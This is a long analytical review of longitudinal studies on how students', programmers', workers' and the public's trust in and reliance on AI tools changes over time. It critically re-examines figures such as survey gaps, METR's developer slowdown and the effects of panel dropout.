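The 34.6-point gap highlighted in the abstract comes from wave 2. By wave 3, the gap on the hardest problem was 46.0 points. One table gives this gap as 80.8 points because it uses an accuracy of 13.0% instead of 47.8%. The gap on the probability problem narrowed slightly in each wave, although Hümmer and colleagues describe the gaps as widening.

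The two percentages behind each gap also come from different groups. The researchers intended the question about correctness for people who had used ChatGPT, while the accuracy figures cover everyone who submitted a solution. On the hardest problem in wave 3, the published 93.8% who thought they were right must be 15 of 16 people, but 23 people submitted solutions, and 11 of those were correct. If the other seven people were all wrong, the 16 had 11 correct solutions and the gap was 25 points. If the other seven were all right, the gap was 69 points. For wave 1, when 7 of 11 people thought they were right, the same calculation gives a gap between −27 and 55 points.

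People in wave 3 were therefore clearly overconfident about the hardest problem, but we can't tell from the figures whether their overconfidence had grown or how far they trusted ChatGPT in particular. The researchers do not separate solutions made with ChatGPT from the rest, so the errors could have come from the chatbot, from people who misused its answer or from people working alone.

### Who changed between the waves

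At least 15 of the 36 participants in wave 2 were new, and at least 13 of the 36 had left by wave 3. This turnover could account for much of the rise in daily use. In wave 2, 23 participants were daily users. If the other 13 had been the ones who left, daily use in wave 3 would have been 100% without anyone changing their habits.

The share of students in the sample also rose from 43% to 61%. That cannot explain the whole increase in daily use since wave 1, because it would have added only 18 points even if every student used AI daily and no staff member did. But people who liked AI may have been more willing to answer another survey about it.

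Hümmer and colleagues ran no significance tests. If we treat waves 1 and 3 as separate random samples, the 0.8-point rise in perceived reliability has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 1.6 points. The real uncertainty is greater because the participants were volunteers. The study also had no comparison group, so a better version of ChatGPT or a change in teaching, rather than experience, could have raised the ratings.

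The share of people who thought all or most AI results were correct rose from 42% to 73% for difficult problems and from 32% to 45% for complex ones, but fell from 83% to 78% for simple ones. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 86% to 91%, then fell to 68%. If these changes are real, people came to trust AI more on difficult problems while feeling less able to check its answers.

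The researchers did not record whether anyone checked ChatGPT's answers. In wave 3, 39% reported the most common way of working, which was to think, search the internet, use ChatGPT and then process the result. An internet search made before ChatGPT answers cannot test the answer, though the order does suggest care.

Larger panels can deal with some of these problems. Of the 600 Chinese students in Zhang's (2026) *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, 524 completed all four questionnaires over 18 months. The questionnaires covered trust, habit and dependence, among other things. Because the same people answered every time, changes in who responded can't create a trend.

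### Trust during a course

In *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025) followed 71 students through a software engineering course at the University of California, San Diego. The students answered a trust survey before and after a lecture on GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and again after a ten-day project in which they used it to add a feature to a large program. During the lecture, the instructor deliberately showed Copilot making mistakes as well as succeeding.

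After the short demonstration in the lecture, 49% of students said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After the ten-day project, 39% said it had risen and 37% said it had fallen. Of those whose trust had risen after the lecture, 40% said it fell during the project.

Shah and colleagues conclude that trust increased on average, but agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only from 2.96 to 3.08 and then 3.15 out of 5, and neither increase was statistically significant. The largest change was in students' belief that they could predict Copilot's behaviour, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture and 3.83 after the project. That belief is close to a claim of good calibration, but nobody tested it by asking students to predict which tasks Copilot would get right.

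In *Will Your Next Pair Programming Partner Be Human?* (2025), 39 students on a semester-long web development course rated the quality of AI answers higher at midterm than at the start, and the ratings held up until the final exam. Their agreement that AI would help them develop skills only under guidance fell before midterm and rose afterwards. So students could think well of the answers while becoming less sure that they could learn from them without guidance.

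But partway through the course, the researchers also gave these students better tools, OpenAI's paid models and premium features of Copilot. A student who had previously used a free chatbot could have been right to rate the answers more highly, even without having learned anything about how to judge them.

An and Wang (2026), in *Student Use of LLMs and the Limits of AI-Generated Question Difficulty*, used four surveys to follow three data science courses at Drexel University over ten weeks. Students used AI more as the term went on, while their average rating of its effect on learning fell from 0.67 to 0.47 on a scale from −1 to 2. Their reports of relying on it too much stayed steady, slightly above the middle of the scale. Of the 94 responses, 48 came from the first survey, and only 14 students answered the final questions about overreliance. Because the surveys were anonymous, An and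 Wang could not tell whether individual students had changed their minds.

In *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026), the share of students using AI for the subject at least weekly rose from 37% to 51% over a semester. Large majorities felt able to judge whether an AI solution was correct at both the start and the end, and worries about accuracy remained widespread. Students' working methods changed more than these attitudes. Descriptions of following AI step by step rose from 7 of 100 to 20 of 99, while descriptions of trying the problem first fell from 45 to 36.

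However, ChatGPT use fell significantly over eight months among 222 students in Dutch higher education, and changes in their trust predicted the changes in use.

### From copying to questioning, and back

Averages don't show when students change in opposite directions. Park, Orozco Vasquez and Conati (2026), in *Characterizing Students' LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning*, analysed 68 students' weekly reports of their AI use in two runs of a research methods course. At home, the students summarised and critiqued academic papers and could use AI if they reported it. They did the same kind of work without help in three midterm exams. Only 23 ever reported using AI.

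One occasional user began by asking for a summary, ideas and explanations, but on the last assignment asked the AI only to check and polish their own draft. Another student first got help with wording, then had the AI write every answer on the last three papers. A third used no AI before the first midterm, then relied on its summaries for all later work. This student's exam scores fell from 65% to 48% and then to 38%.

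Park and colleagues think the exams helped most students adjust, because students could see how using AI had affected their marks. Sixteen of the 23 users were light users. On average, three of them used AI on each assignment before the first midterm, and one did after the second. But the third student did not change approach when their marks fell. An exam also measures what students have learned, not whether the AI's summary was accurate.

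Students who had used AI averaged 71.2% on the first midterm, against 79.6% for the others, and this gap had shrunk to about 2 points by the third. The narrowing doesn't show that active users had learned to use AI better, because the researchers counted as a user anyone who had ever reported using AI on an assignment. By the third exam, that group included people who had given it up weeks before.

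It is also unclear whether the reliance or the difficulty with the work came first, since a student may turn to AI because of a poor mark. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, designed a four-wave study of writing students around a similar question. Their method separates lasting differences between students from changes within each student, so it can test whether a student relies on AI more after their own confidence drops.

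The grading method may also matter. In the research methods course, teachers graded the assignments only for completion, so copying an answer didn't hurt a student's grade until the exam. From the sixth week of the web development course, a program graded students' code by its output, so those students had more reason to look for errors before submitting.

Knowledge of the subject probably also makes a difference. According to *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students notice invented references and obvious errors in familiar areas but miss flawed reasoning in areas they know less well. A beginner who copies may therefore see fewer signs that copying is a bad idea. After the Copilot project, 37% of students wrote that Copilot needed a competent programmer, often because they had to find or fix something it could not.

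Chat logs should be better than surveys for detecting such changes, but so far they have been too short or sparse. In *LLM Chatbots in High School Programming* (2025), 18 students sent 480 queries during a course. The proportion of queries that were requests for solutions drifted down but fluctuated, and students sent so few queries in later weeks that the researchers drew no firm conclusion.

In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) examined 315 conversations in which 182 students at Johns Hopkins University used ChatGPT for quizzes in subjects such as physics and economics in autumn 2023. For each conversation, they coded whether ChatGPT was right, whether its answer was relevant, whether the student followed it and whether the student's final answer was correct. Poor patterns of reliance often persisted from one conversation to the next. But students averaged fewer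 than two conversations each, in 30-minute sessions, so the study provides little evidence about learning over a semester.

Even complete chat logs don't show why students used answers as they did. In *Relying on LLMs* (2026), students marked in their own logs which answers they had copied and which they had used to help them think, then explained why. Researchers could repeat this exercise throughout a course to distinguish students who copy because they trust the chatbot from those who copy because they have run out of time.

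### Teaching students about errors

Showing students Copilot's errors does not make them all trust it less. After the Copilot lecture, 75% of students whose trust had fallen mentioned its incorrect code, but so did 26% of those whose trust had risen. Some students in the second group may have felt that they now knew what to look out for. Everyone attended the same lecture, so there is no way to tell how much the examples of errors contributed to the changes in trust.

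A more controlled approach is to plant errors in the answers. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots and then tested them. If another model classified the instructions as unclear, too vague or incoherent, the system rewrote the reply so that it was false but just as fluent. The children were not told about this and could not turn it off.

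Planting errors lets researchers see whether children spot a plausible one, but these errors stopped once a child's instructions were good enough. A child who noticed this might conclude that a well-instructed chatbot can be trusted, even though real chatbots also give false answers to clear requests. To teach calibration, the planted errors should follow the pattern of a real model's errors as closely as possible.

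Students interviewed for *Verified, not generated* (2026) had used AI-generated study materials that a teaching assistant had verified. One student, who had seen ChatGPT get summaries wrong, was cautious at first but then relaxed. Another said that the verification had made them more critical, and a third asked a friend whether they had checked a ChatGPT summary against the original. Relaxing is reasonable when an expert has checked the text, but students who became equally relaxed about unchecked chatbot output would be trusting it too much.

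*Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) describes a writing course in which several students were sceptical of AI at first, especially of the sources it suggested, and one said they gradually came to trust it more. Most of the eight students who wrote about trust described theirs as partial or conditional. Students may therefore come to trust AI more while staying wary of particular failures, but these students may also have written what they thought their teacher wanted to read.

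The clearest evidence that teaching can change trust comes from an undergraduate science course that randomly assigned students to different rules for using AI. Some had to write an answer before consulting a weaker language model, some had to evaluate its output, and the rest could use AI freely. Over the semester, judgments of the AI's credibility fell most among those who had to write first. Having their own answer to compare with the model's may have helped them notice where the two differed. Whether their lower trust was better calibrated depends on how often the model was right.

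### Course rules, deadlines and novelty

Students may check AI answers less often as a course goes on, even if their beliefs about the AI's accuracy stay the same. Suppose a student checks answers only when the assignment is due more than a day later. In the second week, 80% of the student's questions come early enough to check. By the twelfth week, when exams and other assignments compete for time, only 30% do, although the student expects as many errors as before. *Verified, not generated* makes the related point that students with paid jobs or a second language have less time and confidence for checking.

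Assignments also change during a semester, and if they become harder, students may follow AI more because they can no longer solve the problems alone. Differences between courses can be as large as changes over time. In the Drexel study, students of big data and cloud computing reported more overreliance and generated more code than students in a machine learning course during the same ten weeks.

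The effects of experience are especially hard to separate from the effects of rule changes when several rules change at once. *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026) describes a second programming course that began to allow AI in autumn 2025. Office-hour visits rose from 2.4 per student in the previous term to 3.1. The course also began to allow retakes that term, so students may have visited to prepare for those, or they may have been questioning AI answers and seeking help from people. The researchers had no control group and do not claim that AI caused the increase.

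*Designing for Learning with Generative AI is a Wicked Problem* (2025) followed students on a creative media course through a semester in which they did tasks with and without AI and learned to evaluate its output. Of the 54 students, 14 completed four interviews over the semester, and the researchers focused on the two who gave the most detailed and thought-provoking accounts. Choosing the most articulate students can make development look more orderly than it is. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) instead relied on students' recollections of how their skills had developed, and recommends studies that measure the change as it happens.

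Novelty could raise or lower the early figures. Students may test a new tool with trick questions and check every answer, or be so impressed that they check nothing, and either phase can pass within weeks. *Three Years with Classroom AI in Introductory Programming* (2026) argues that short studies cannot separate novelty effects from lasting changes, and compares three yearly groups of students. But later groups start with more experience of AI and use newer models, so a difference between groups could come from better judgement by the students, better answers from the models, or both.

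## Workers followed over weeks and months

Workers may use the same tool on similar tasks for years, which gives them more time to learn about it than students get in a semester, but nobody grades their results. The workplace studies described here mostly follow programmers, who can run much of what a chatbot gives them and see whether it works. If use improves calibration anywhere, it should do so among programmers.

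### Three weeks with a coding assistant

In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial among engineers at a large software company. They assigned people who had not used GitHub's Copilot either to start using it or to use no such tool for three weeks. A third group, who already used Copilot, kept using it. Everyone rated a list of statements from 1 to 5 before and after, and received a short diary to fill in each day. The final sample was 106 people, including 35 new users.

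Among the new users, agreement that AI coding tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51, and agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61. Their trust in the tools showed no statistically significant change. Butler and colleagues conclude that views of trustworthiness "remained unchanged", but the sample is too small to show that. If trust ratings varied about as much as the others, the study would probably have missed a real rise of a quarter of a point. Agreement that the tools "generate correct code", the statement closest to expecting answers to be right, rose from 2.71 to 3.0 and narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). A safer conclusion is that opinions of usefulness rose about twice as much as opinions of correctness.

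The survey at the start showed a similar split. Of the engineers who already had some weeks of experience with Copilot, 86% found AI coding tools useful, compared with 44% of the rest, but only about 20% of each group trusted the code. That comparison alone couldn't show that use changes people's opinions, because those who found Copilot useless had presumably stopped using it. The trial makes such an effect more believable.

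A user can reasonably find a tool useful without trusting it much. Suppose it takes ten seconds to read and reject a bad suggestion, and a good one saves a minute. The tool then saves time overall if more than one suggestion in seven is good. One engineer wrote that some suggestions had led them "down the wrong path" but still prompted a different way of thinking about the problem. Others described learning where the tool was weak. One reported that it got configuration files wrong more often than right. Nobody scored the suggestions, so the accuracy of such beliefs is unknown.

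The company's records of code changes, completed work and coding hours showed no significant effect of Copilot. With so few participants and only three weeks, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Butler and colleagues recommend studies of six months to a year.

### Six months of checking and supervising

In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, Vella and Blincoe (2026) surveyed professional software engineers who used AI, first in October 2024 and again in April 2025. Of the 158 eligible people in the first survey, 95 also completed the second. In both surveys, the engineers rated whether AI made them spend more or less time on each of six kinds of task, with 3 meaning no difference. Vella and Blincoe averaged the three ratings for creating software (designing, writing and restructuring code) and the three for verifying it (reviewing, testing and debugging).

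| Rating | October 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2.10 | 1.92 |
| Reviewing code | 2.93 | 3.16 |
| Testing | 2.52 | 2.77 |
| All creation tasks | 2.51 | 2.40 |
| All verification tasks | 2.77 | 2.92 |
| Verification minus creation | 0.26 | 0.53 |

Only the change in the last row was statistically significant. It suggests that verification became a larger share of these engineers' work, a shift that office workers also reported in the survey by Lee and colleagues. But it doesn't show that the engineers checked each piece of AI output more carefully. The average rating for testing was still below 3 in April, so engineers generally felt that they tested less with AI than they would have without it.

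The averages also combine changes in opposite directions. The rating for testing rose for 42% of the engineers and fell for 22%. In written comments, one engineer recalled being "a lot more cautious" and doing much more fact-checking six months earlier. Another reported spending more and more time asking whether code was correct, secure and maintainable. Either change could have been right, depending on the tools the engineer used, and 82% of the engineers had changed their combination of tools between the surveys.

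Their worries changed too. The share who ranked the quality of AI code as their main concern fell from 44% to 36%, while the share who put maintainability first rose from 3% to 19%. Only the change in the ranking of maintainability was statistically significant. One would expect this shift if experience teaches people about failures that take longer to appear. A programmer can see within minutes that code doesn't run, but may need months to discover that it is hard to modify.

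The engineers' views on how AI affected their productivity hardly changed. In both surveys, 84% said AI had improved it, and 77% gave the same rating both times. But the share who said AI had worsened their concentration, mental effort or access to feedback rose from 14% to 27%. Changes in these ratings were not associated with changes in perceived productivity. The engineers' belief may have remained stable because it was correct or because their daily work did little to test it.

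### Growing comfort with delegation

Workers increasingly hand AI agents whole tasks, such as arranging a series of events by email. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks invitations to speak at a university seminar, proposes the next step and drafts the messages. Users can edit its rules and email templates, and it applies the changes from then on. Users became more comfortable letting the system plan.

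Ten people from a university, all daily users of generative AI, used an AI system to schedule four speakers on four dates, in two one-hour sessions on consecutive days. A language model wrote the speakers' replies. On a seven-point scale, the participants' average comfort with letting the system do the planning rose from about 5 to about 6.5. Their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8, and with letting it also send them from about 3 to 4.3. Their rating of how much they relied on the system rose from 4.90 after the first session to 5.75 after the second.

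Some participants described how they would check less. One planned to stop reading replies one by one and look at the system's communication history instead. Another had begun to skim because the system asks the user for guidance when it meets a situation that its rules don't cover. In a separate test on 100 messages, this feature was right on 93%, and its mistakes could include missed problems as well as needless questions. Long and colleagues did not compare users' growing comfort with the number of errors the system made, so it's unclear whether the comfort was justified. Some of it probably was, because participants' edits had made the system better suited to them. They were also practising on simulated speakers, so a clumsy email could not offend a real person.

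Long and colleagues also followed two PhD students who used the system to organise three real events, over 4, 7 and 12 days. Both rehearsed for at least two hours beforehand and had to approve every action. They reported that the system saved effort, and the rules they had built up reduced reviewing. But one found that real replies raised problems the rehearsals had not, and returned to the simulation to revise the rules. These events provided only logs and comments from two people, so the rise from 5 to 6.5 is not evidence of how comfort changes over weeks of real work.

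### Slower with AI, but convinced of the opposite

Few workplace studies check people's beliefs about a tool against measurements. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for time saved in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

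The measure was

**change in time = average time with AI ÷ average time without AI − 1**

The table applies the results to a task that would take two hours without AI.

| | Change in time | Two-hour task with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 74 minutes |
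| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |

The size of the slowdown is uncertain (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The developers' forecast was 43 points away from the measured result, and by the end of the trial their belief had moved only 4 points toward that result.

Developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the time the tasks took (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), so their mistake did not come from general ignorance of their own work. They had themselves logged the times that contradicted their belief, and screen recordings gave a similar slowdown.

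The developers also did not simply trust bad code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI code, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. Developers can know that a tool is often wrong and still misjudge how much its mistakes slow them down. The trial is therefore evidence about how well people assess a tool's benefit. It did not measure how often developers expected the AI's code to be right, so it does not test calibration in the sense used so far.

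### Why finishing many tasks did not correct the belief

The developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it. Someone who spent two and a half hours on a task with AI never found out whether it would have taken two hours or four without it. If the task took longer than predicted, they could conclude that it was harder than it looked.

Comparing averages would not have helped an individual developer much either. Each did about 15 tasks, perhaps eight with AI and seven without. Suppose task times average two hours, with a standard deviation of 90 minutes. The two averages would then typically differ by about 47 minutes by chance alone. A 19% slowdown adds only about 23 minutes to a two-hour task. Becker and colleagues could detect the slowdown because they pooled the tasks of all 16 developers and adjusted for how long each task was expected to take.

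Working with AI may also feel quicker than it is. One developer said it "felt like less effort", and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems, although a third noticed no difference. In the recordings, developers who could use AI spent less time writing code and searching for information, and more time prompting, waiting, reviewing output and doing nothing visible on screen. If people judge time by effort, they may underestimate how long they spend waiting. Some may also have been willing to work more slowly if the work felt easier, since 69% kept using Cursor after the trial.

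The developers' belief that AI saved time could have made them slower. AI was optional on the tasks that allowed it, so developers who knew it was slowing them down could have stopped using it. Becker and colleagues suggest that their optimism about AI led them to use it too much.

More practice made no clear difference to the slowdown. It was similar when the researchers left out each developer's first eight tasks with AI, and across the first 30 to 50 hours of using Cursor. The one developer with more than 50 hours' experience appeared to be about 25% quicker with AI. After the paper came out, however, another developer, who had been slower with AI, reported more than 100 hours' experience before the trial. Together, their results show roughly no effect, but two developers are too few to establish what long experience does.

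These results apply to tools that are now well out of date and to people who knew their code unusually well. The slowdown was larger on tasks where developers had a lot of relevant experience, so someone working on unfamiliar software might have saved time even with those tools.

### What newer tools changed

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and newer tools. For the ten who had been in the original trial, METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

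If the returning developers had still believed that AI saved them 20%, they would have been almost exactly right, but only because the tools had improved.

METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

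The same changes make it harder for workers to judge the benefit themselves. A developer who always works with AI has no recent experience of working without it for comparison, and one who supervises four agents can't easily say how much time any one job took. Developers who avoid working without AI may be right about how much it helps them, but they will become less able to notice if they are wrong.

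Expectations seem to have risen as well. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question's wording. Respondents with more experience with AI tools reported larger gains in value, which could reflect greater skill, more suitable work or more optimism. METR could inspect the public work of two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

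The survey and the second trial involved different people and somewhat different tools, so the gap between a threefold gain and an 18% saving does not measure overconfidence. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR leans towards this explanation, but its staff may have overcorrected or had work that suited AI less. Learning about a measured result may do more to correct users' beliefs about time savings than another month of use.

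A newer method gives everyone the same task. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people spent eight hours making a program run faster with one of two randomly assigned Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. That is a large difference, but the pilot didn't measure how either model compares with working unaided. Researchers using this method could also ask people to estimate how much their model had helped, then check the estimates against the results of people who had a different one.

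### When someone else meets the errors

Whether workers learn from errors also depends on who has to deal with them. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied a tool that was not a chatbot but whose errors directly affect the user. They gave it to 51 gig drivers, who carry passengers or deliver food through apps. The tool recommended when to work and estimated what the drivers would earn. A driver who follows the advice finds out at the end of the shift how much they earned. Drivers' trust in the tool and their willingness to rely on it depended on how accurate they thought its estimates were.

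Even this feedback was incomplete. Earnings vary from day to day, so one bad evening does not prove an estimate wrong, and drivers who work only the recommended hours never learn what they would have earned at other times. Showing a range of likely earnings improved trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected the visible uncertainty to reduce it. A driver who has seen a range is less likely to blame the tool for an ordinary bad evening.

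In an organisation, a colleague or customer may discover an error that the worker missed. Suppose a worker uses an AI to produce 100 drafts and ten contain an error, so the AI's true accuracy is 90%. The worker finds four of the errors before passing the drafts on, and a colleague finds four of the other six. If the colleague sends those four drafts back, the worker knows of eight errors and could estimate the AI's accuracy at 92%. If the colleague corrects them without telling the worker, the worker knows of only four errors and could estimate it at 96%.

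Programming has many such handovers. Vella and Blincoe cite an analysis of open-source projects in which experienced core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived but wrote 19% less original code. Less experienced contributors accounted for most of the overall gain in productivity. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites company data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. A contributor in such a team could truthfully report that AI had made them quicker, because other people were spending the extra time.

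Reviewers sometimes tell authors about their errors, and expecting a review can make people more careful. The developers in METR's first trial worked on projects with strict standards, and all said they submitted only high-quality code. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes on further changes to tasks that allowed AI and 9 minutes on the others, a difference that could be due to chance. One engineer in Vella and Blincoe's study would not risk their reputation on an AI answer and always looked for confirmation elsewhere. By contrast, some office workers in Lee and colleagues' survey left the checking to whoever received the work next.

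Outside programming, feedback about errors can reach the worker even less directly. A customer who gets a wrong answer from a support agent may call again and reach someone else. A patient harmed by a mistake in a medical note may be under another doctor's care by the time anyone notices. A lawyer who cites an invented case will probably hear about it from the judge or the other side, but one who overlooks a helpful precedent because the chatbot left it out may never know. Employers could pass on some of this information by recording which errors came from AI drafts and telling the people who approved those drafts.

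## Members of the public followed over weeks and months

Outside class and work, people ask chatbots about recipes, symptoms, holidays and arguments with relatives, and often never find out whether the answers were right. Their opinions of a chatbot can therefore change a lot even if they never learn how accurate it is.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included setting boundaries and repairing strained relationships. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three versions. One retained nothing between sessions, another received summaries of the earlier conversations, and the third received a profile based on a long questionnaire the participant had filled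 in beforehand.

Participants rated the chatbot after every session. The table shows the trends for people whose chatbot retained nothing.

| Rating | Change per session | Change from first to fifth session |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the chatbot | +0.15 | +0.60 |
| Competence | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Usefulness | +0.14 | +0.56 |
| Depth of what the participant disclosed | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Readiness to take its advice | +0.08 | +0.32 |
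| Appropriateness of its responses | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The other two groups showed similar trends. The only clear exception was readiness to take advice, which started lower and rose faster in the group with questionnaire profiles.

These changes are moderate. Closeness rose by about three-quarters of the standard deviation of one person's ratings from day to day, the unit Akbulut and colleagues used for their effect sizes. Judging by the published standard errors, the standard deviation between people was about twice as large, so the rise was only about a third of that.

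Nobody scored the advice, so the experiment can't show whether the higher ratings of competence were more accurate. The chatbot that retained nothing presumably gave advice of about the same quality all week. Participants may have learned to describe their problems better, or the later topics may have suited the chatbot. Participants may also just have come to like the chatbot as it became familiar. Ratings of appropriateness stayed flat, which is slight evidence that the responses didn't improve, though "appropriate" could mean tactful rather than correct. Five days is also too short for participants to find out whether, for example, a conversation with an estranged brother did any good.

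Akbulut and colleagues attribute the rising ratings mainly to repeated exposure. This is plausible, but they randomised only which kind of chatbot people used. Everyone had five sessions, and no group rated a chatbot repeatedly without talking to it. About 10% of those who completed the first session dropped out before the fifth, and people who were losing patience with the chatbot may have been more likely to leave.

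The only task with wrong answers came after the last session. Participants had to think of unusual uses for a household object, and an AI offered suggestions, some of which were impossible. The researchers told participants that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. People who had used a personalised chatbot did not accept reliably more impossible suggestions than the others. Those whose chatbot had remembered earlier conversations accepted, on average, about 0.5 more of the plausible suggestions (p = 0.027, uncorrected for the many comparisons). Akbulut and colleagues treat this as possible susceptibility to the AI, but accepting a plausible suggestion is not an error. Because participants did the task only once, it can't show whether five days of use made them better or worse at spotting bad suggestions.

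### Four weeks with Snapchat's My AI

People in that experiment were assigned topics and talked to a chatbot they used only in the study. Landerberg, Flatmo and Said (2026), in *Trust as a Situated User State in Social LLM-Based Chatbots*, instead used qualitative surveys to follow 27 users of My AI, the chatbot built into the messaging app Snapchat, over four weeks. Users adjusted their expectations of My AI, changed how they wrote prompts, and became more deliberate about when to rely on it, rather than simply trusting it more or less.

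Some of these adjustments could improve calibration, for example if a user learned that My AI was good for ideas but poor on local news. But better prompts complicate the comparison because they can close the overconfidence gap by making the answers more accurate, even if users' trust doesn't change.

Trust also depended on things that had less to do with accuracy, including My AI's humanlike manner, worries about privacy and trust in Snapchat itself. Fluent conversation kept people engaged, but Landerberg and colleagues found that too humanlike a manner, or too little openness about how the system worked, could undermine trust over time. The study had 27 participants and did not compare their expectations with My AI's accuracy, so it is better evidence of how trust changes than of whether it becomes more justified.

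### Ten months of falling willingness to delegate

A longer study seems to contradict the rising ratings. WRKdefined, a podcast network, summarises a six-wave study of over 1,000 Americans who became less willing to delegate tasks to AI and disclose information to it over ten months. The decline was largest for personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary gives no effect sizes.

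The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, ran a panel of this kind. Henestrosa (2025) reports in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* that IWM recruited 1,007 Americans online in September 2024 and questioned them every two months until July 2025. By the last wave, 514 (51%) remained. Ehrhardt, in *From Creepiness to Delegation*, gives 434 for that wave, probably because of different exclusions.

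The share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89% over the six waves, but dropout alone could account for the increase. The number of users in the panel fell from about 766 to 459, and the number of non-users from 241 to 55. The percentages would be the same if 60% of the original users and 23% of the original non-users had stayed and nobody had started using AI. Some people probably did start, but the totals can't show how many.

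According to Luther and Kimmerle's *Handing over the Pen*, the questions on delegation had participants choose, on a four-point scale, how much AI help they would want with eight writing tasks. The tasks listed in IWM's *Database API Reference* include a work email, a job application, a meeting summary, a personal letter, a birthday invitation and a condolence card. The panel's trust scales measured users' opinions of their favourite AI but did not record how often its answers were right.

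The project's conference abstracts do not give the size of the decline in delegation either. IWM has put the anonymised answers online, so other researchers could calculate it. They would need to analyse the tasks separately, because the codebook's combined average for all eight could understate a decline in only some of them. For example, if the four professional tasks stayed at 2.8 and the four personal ones fell from 2.2 to 1.8, the average would fall only from 2.5 to 2.3. They should also compare the same people's first and last answers, since people who stay in a panel may differ from those who leave.

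Participants' intention to use AI also declined. Luther and Sarigül report in *From Tools to Companions* that it started high and then fell, with a small upturn. People who join a study of AI when they are unusually keen on it will tend to become less keen whatever happens. Participants may also have tired of answering the same questions. The surveys also defined AI broadly. IWM's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* names Siri and Alexa alongside ChatGPT and Claude, so a general answer about AI could partly reflect disappointment with a voice assistant.

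WRKdefined describes the decline in willingness to delegate as "a calibration process", which goes too far without a measure of accuracy. Chatbots improved between September 2024 and July 2025, so people who decided what to delegate purely by accuracy should have become more willing to delegate. If people started out far too trusting, delegating less could have brought their trust closer to the chatbots' actual accuracy, but the reported results can't show whether that happened.

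### Why ratings can rise while delegation falls

The two studies had different participants and asked different questions. Akbulut and colleagues asked how competent a particular chatbot seemed after a few days of advice, while IWM asked how much AI help people would want with a condolence card. Someone can be sure that a chatbot would write a good card and still want to write it themselves.

The decision to delegate a piece of writing can be put in minutes:

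**value of delegating = time saved − chance of a bad draft × time lost to a bad draft − value of writing it oneself**

Suppose a chatbot saves someone 20 minutes on a letter to a friend, but a bad draft takes 60 minutes to fix. At first, they expect 20% of drafts to be bad and would give up 5 minutes to write the letter personally, so using the chatbot leaves them 3 minutes better off on average. Later, they expect only 10% to be bad, but they have received a few letters that were obviously written by AI and would give up 15 minutes to avoid sending one. Using the chatbot now leaves them a minute worse off on average, even though they trust its drafts more.

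People seem to care about more than errors when deciding what to delegate to AI. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey about AI agents, gave respondents a list of possible reasons for not delegating, including enjoyment of the task, its personal nature, discomfort about sharing information and the consequences of AI errors. In *AI Delegates with a Dual Focus* (2024), participants were least willing to accept delegation in intimate and personal matters, such as dealings with family and close friends. Interviews with Chinese middle-school students in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) showed a similar division. One student would give up their own answer to a school question if a chatbot gave a different one, but another would not turn to a chatbot with a real emotional difficulty.

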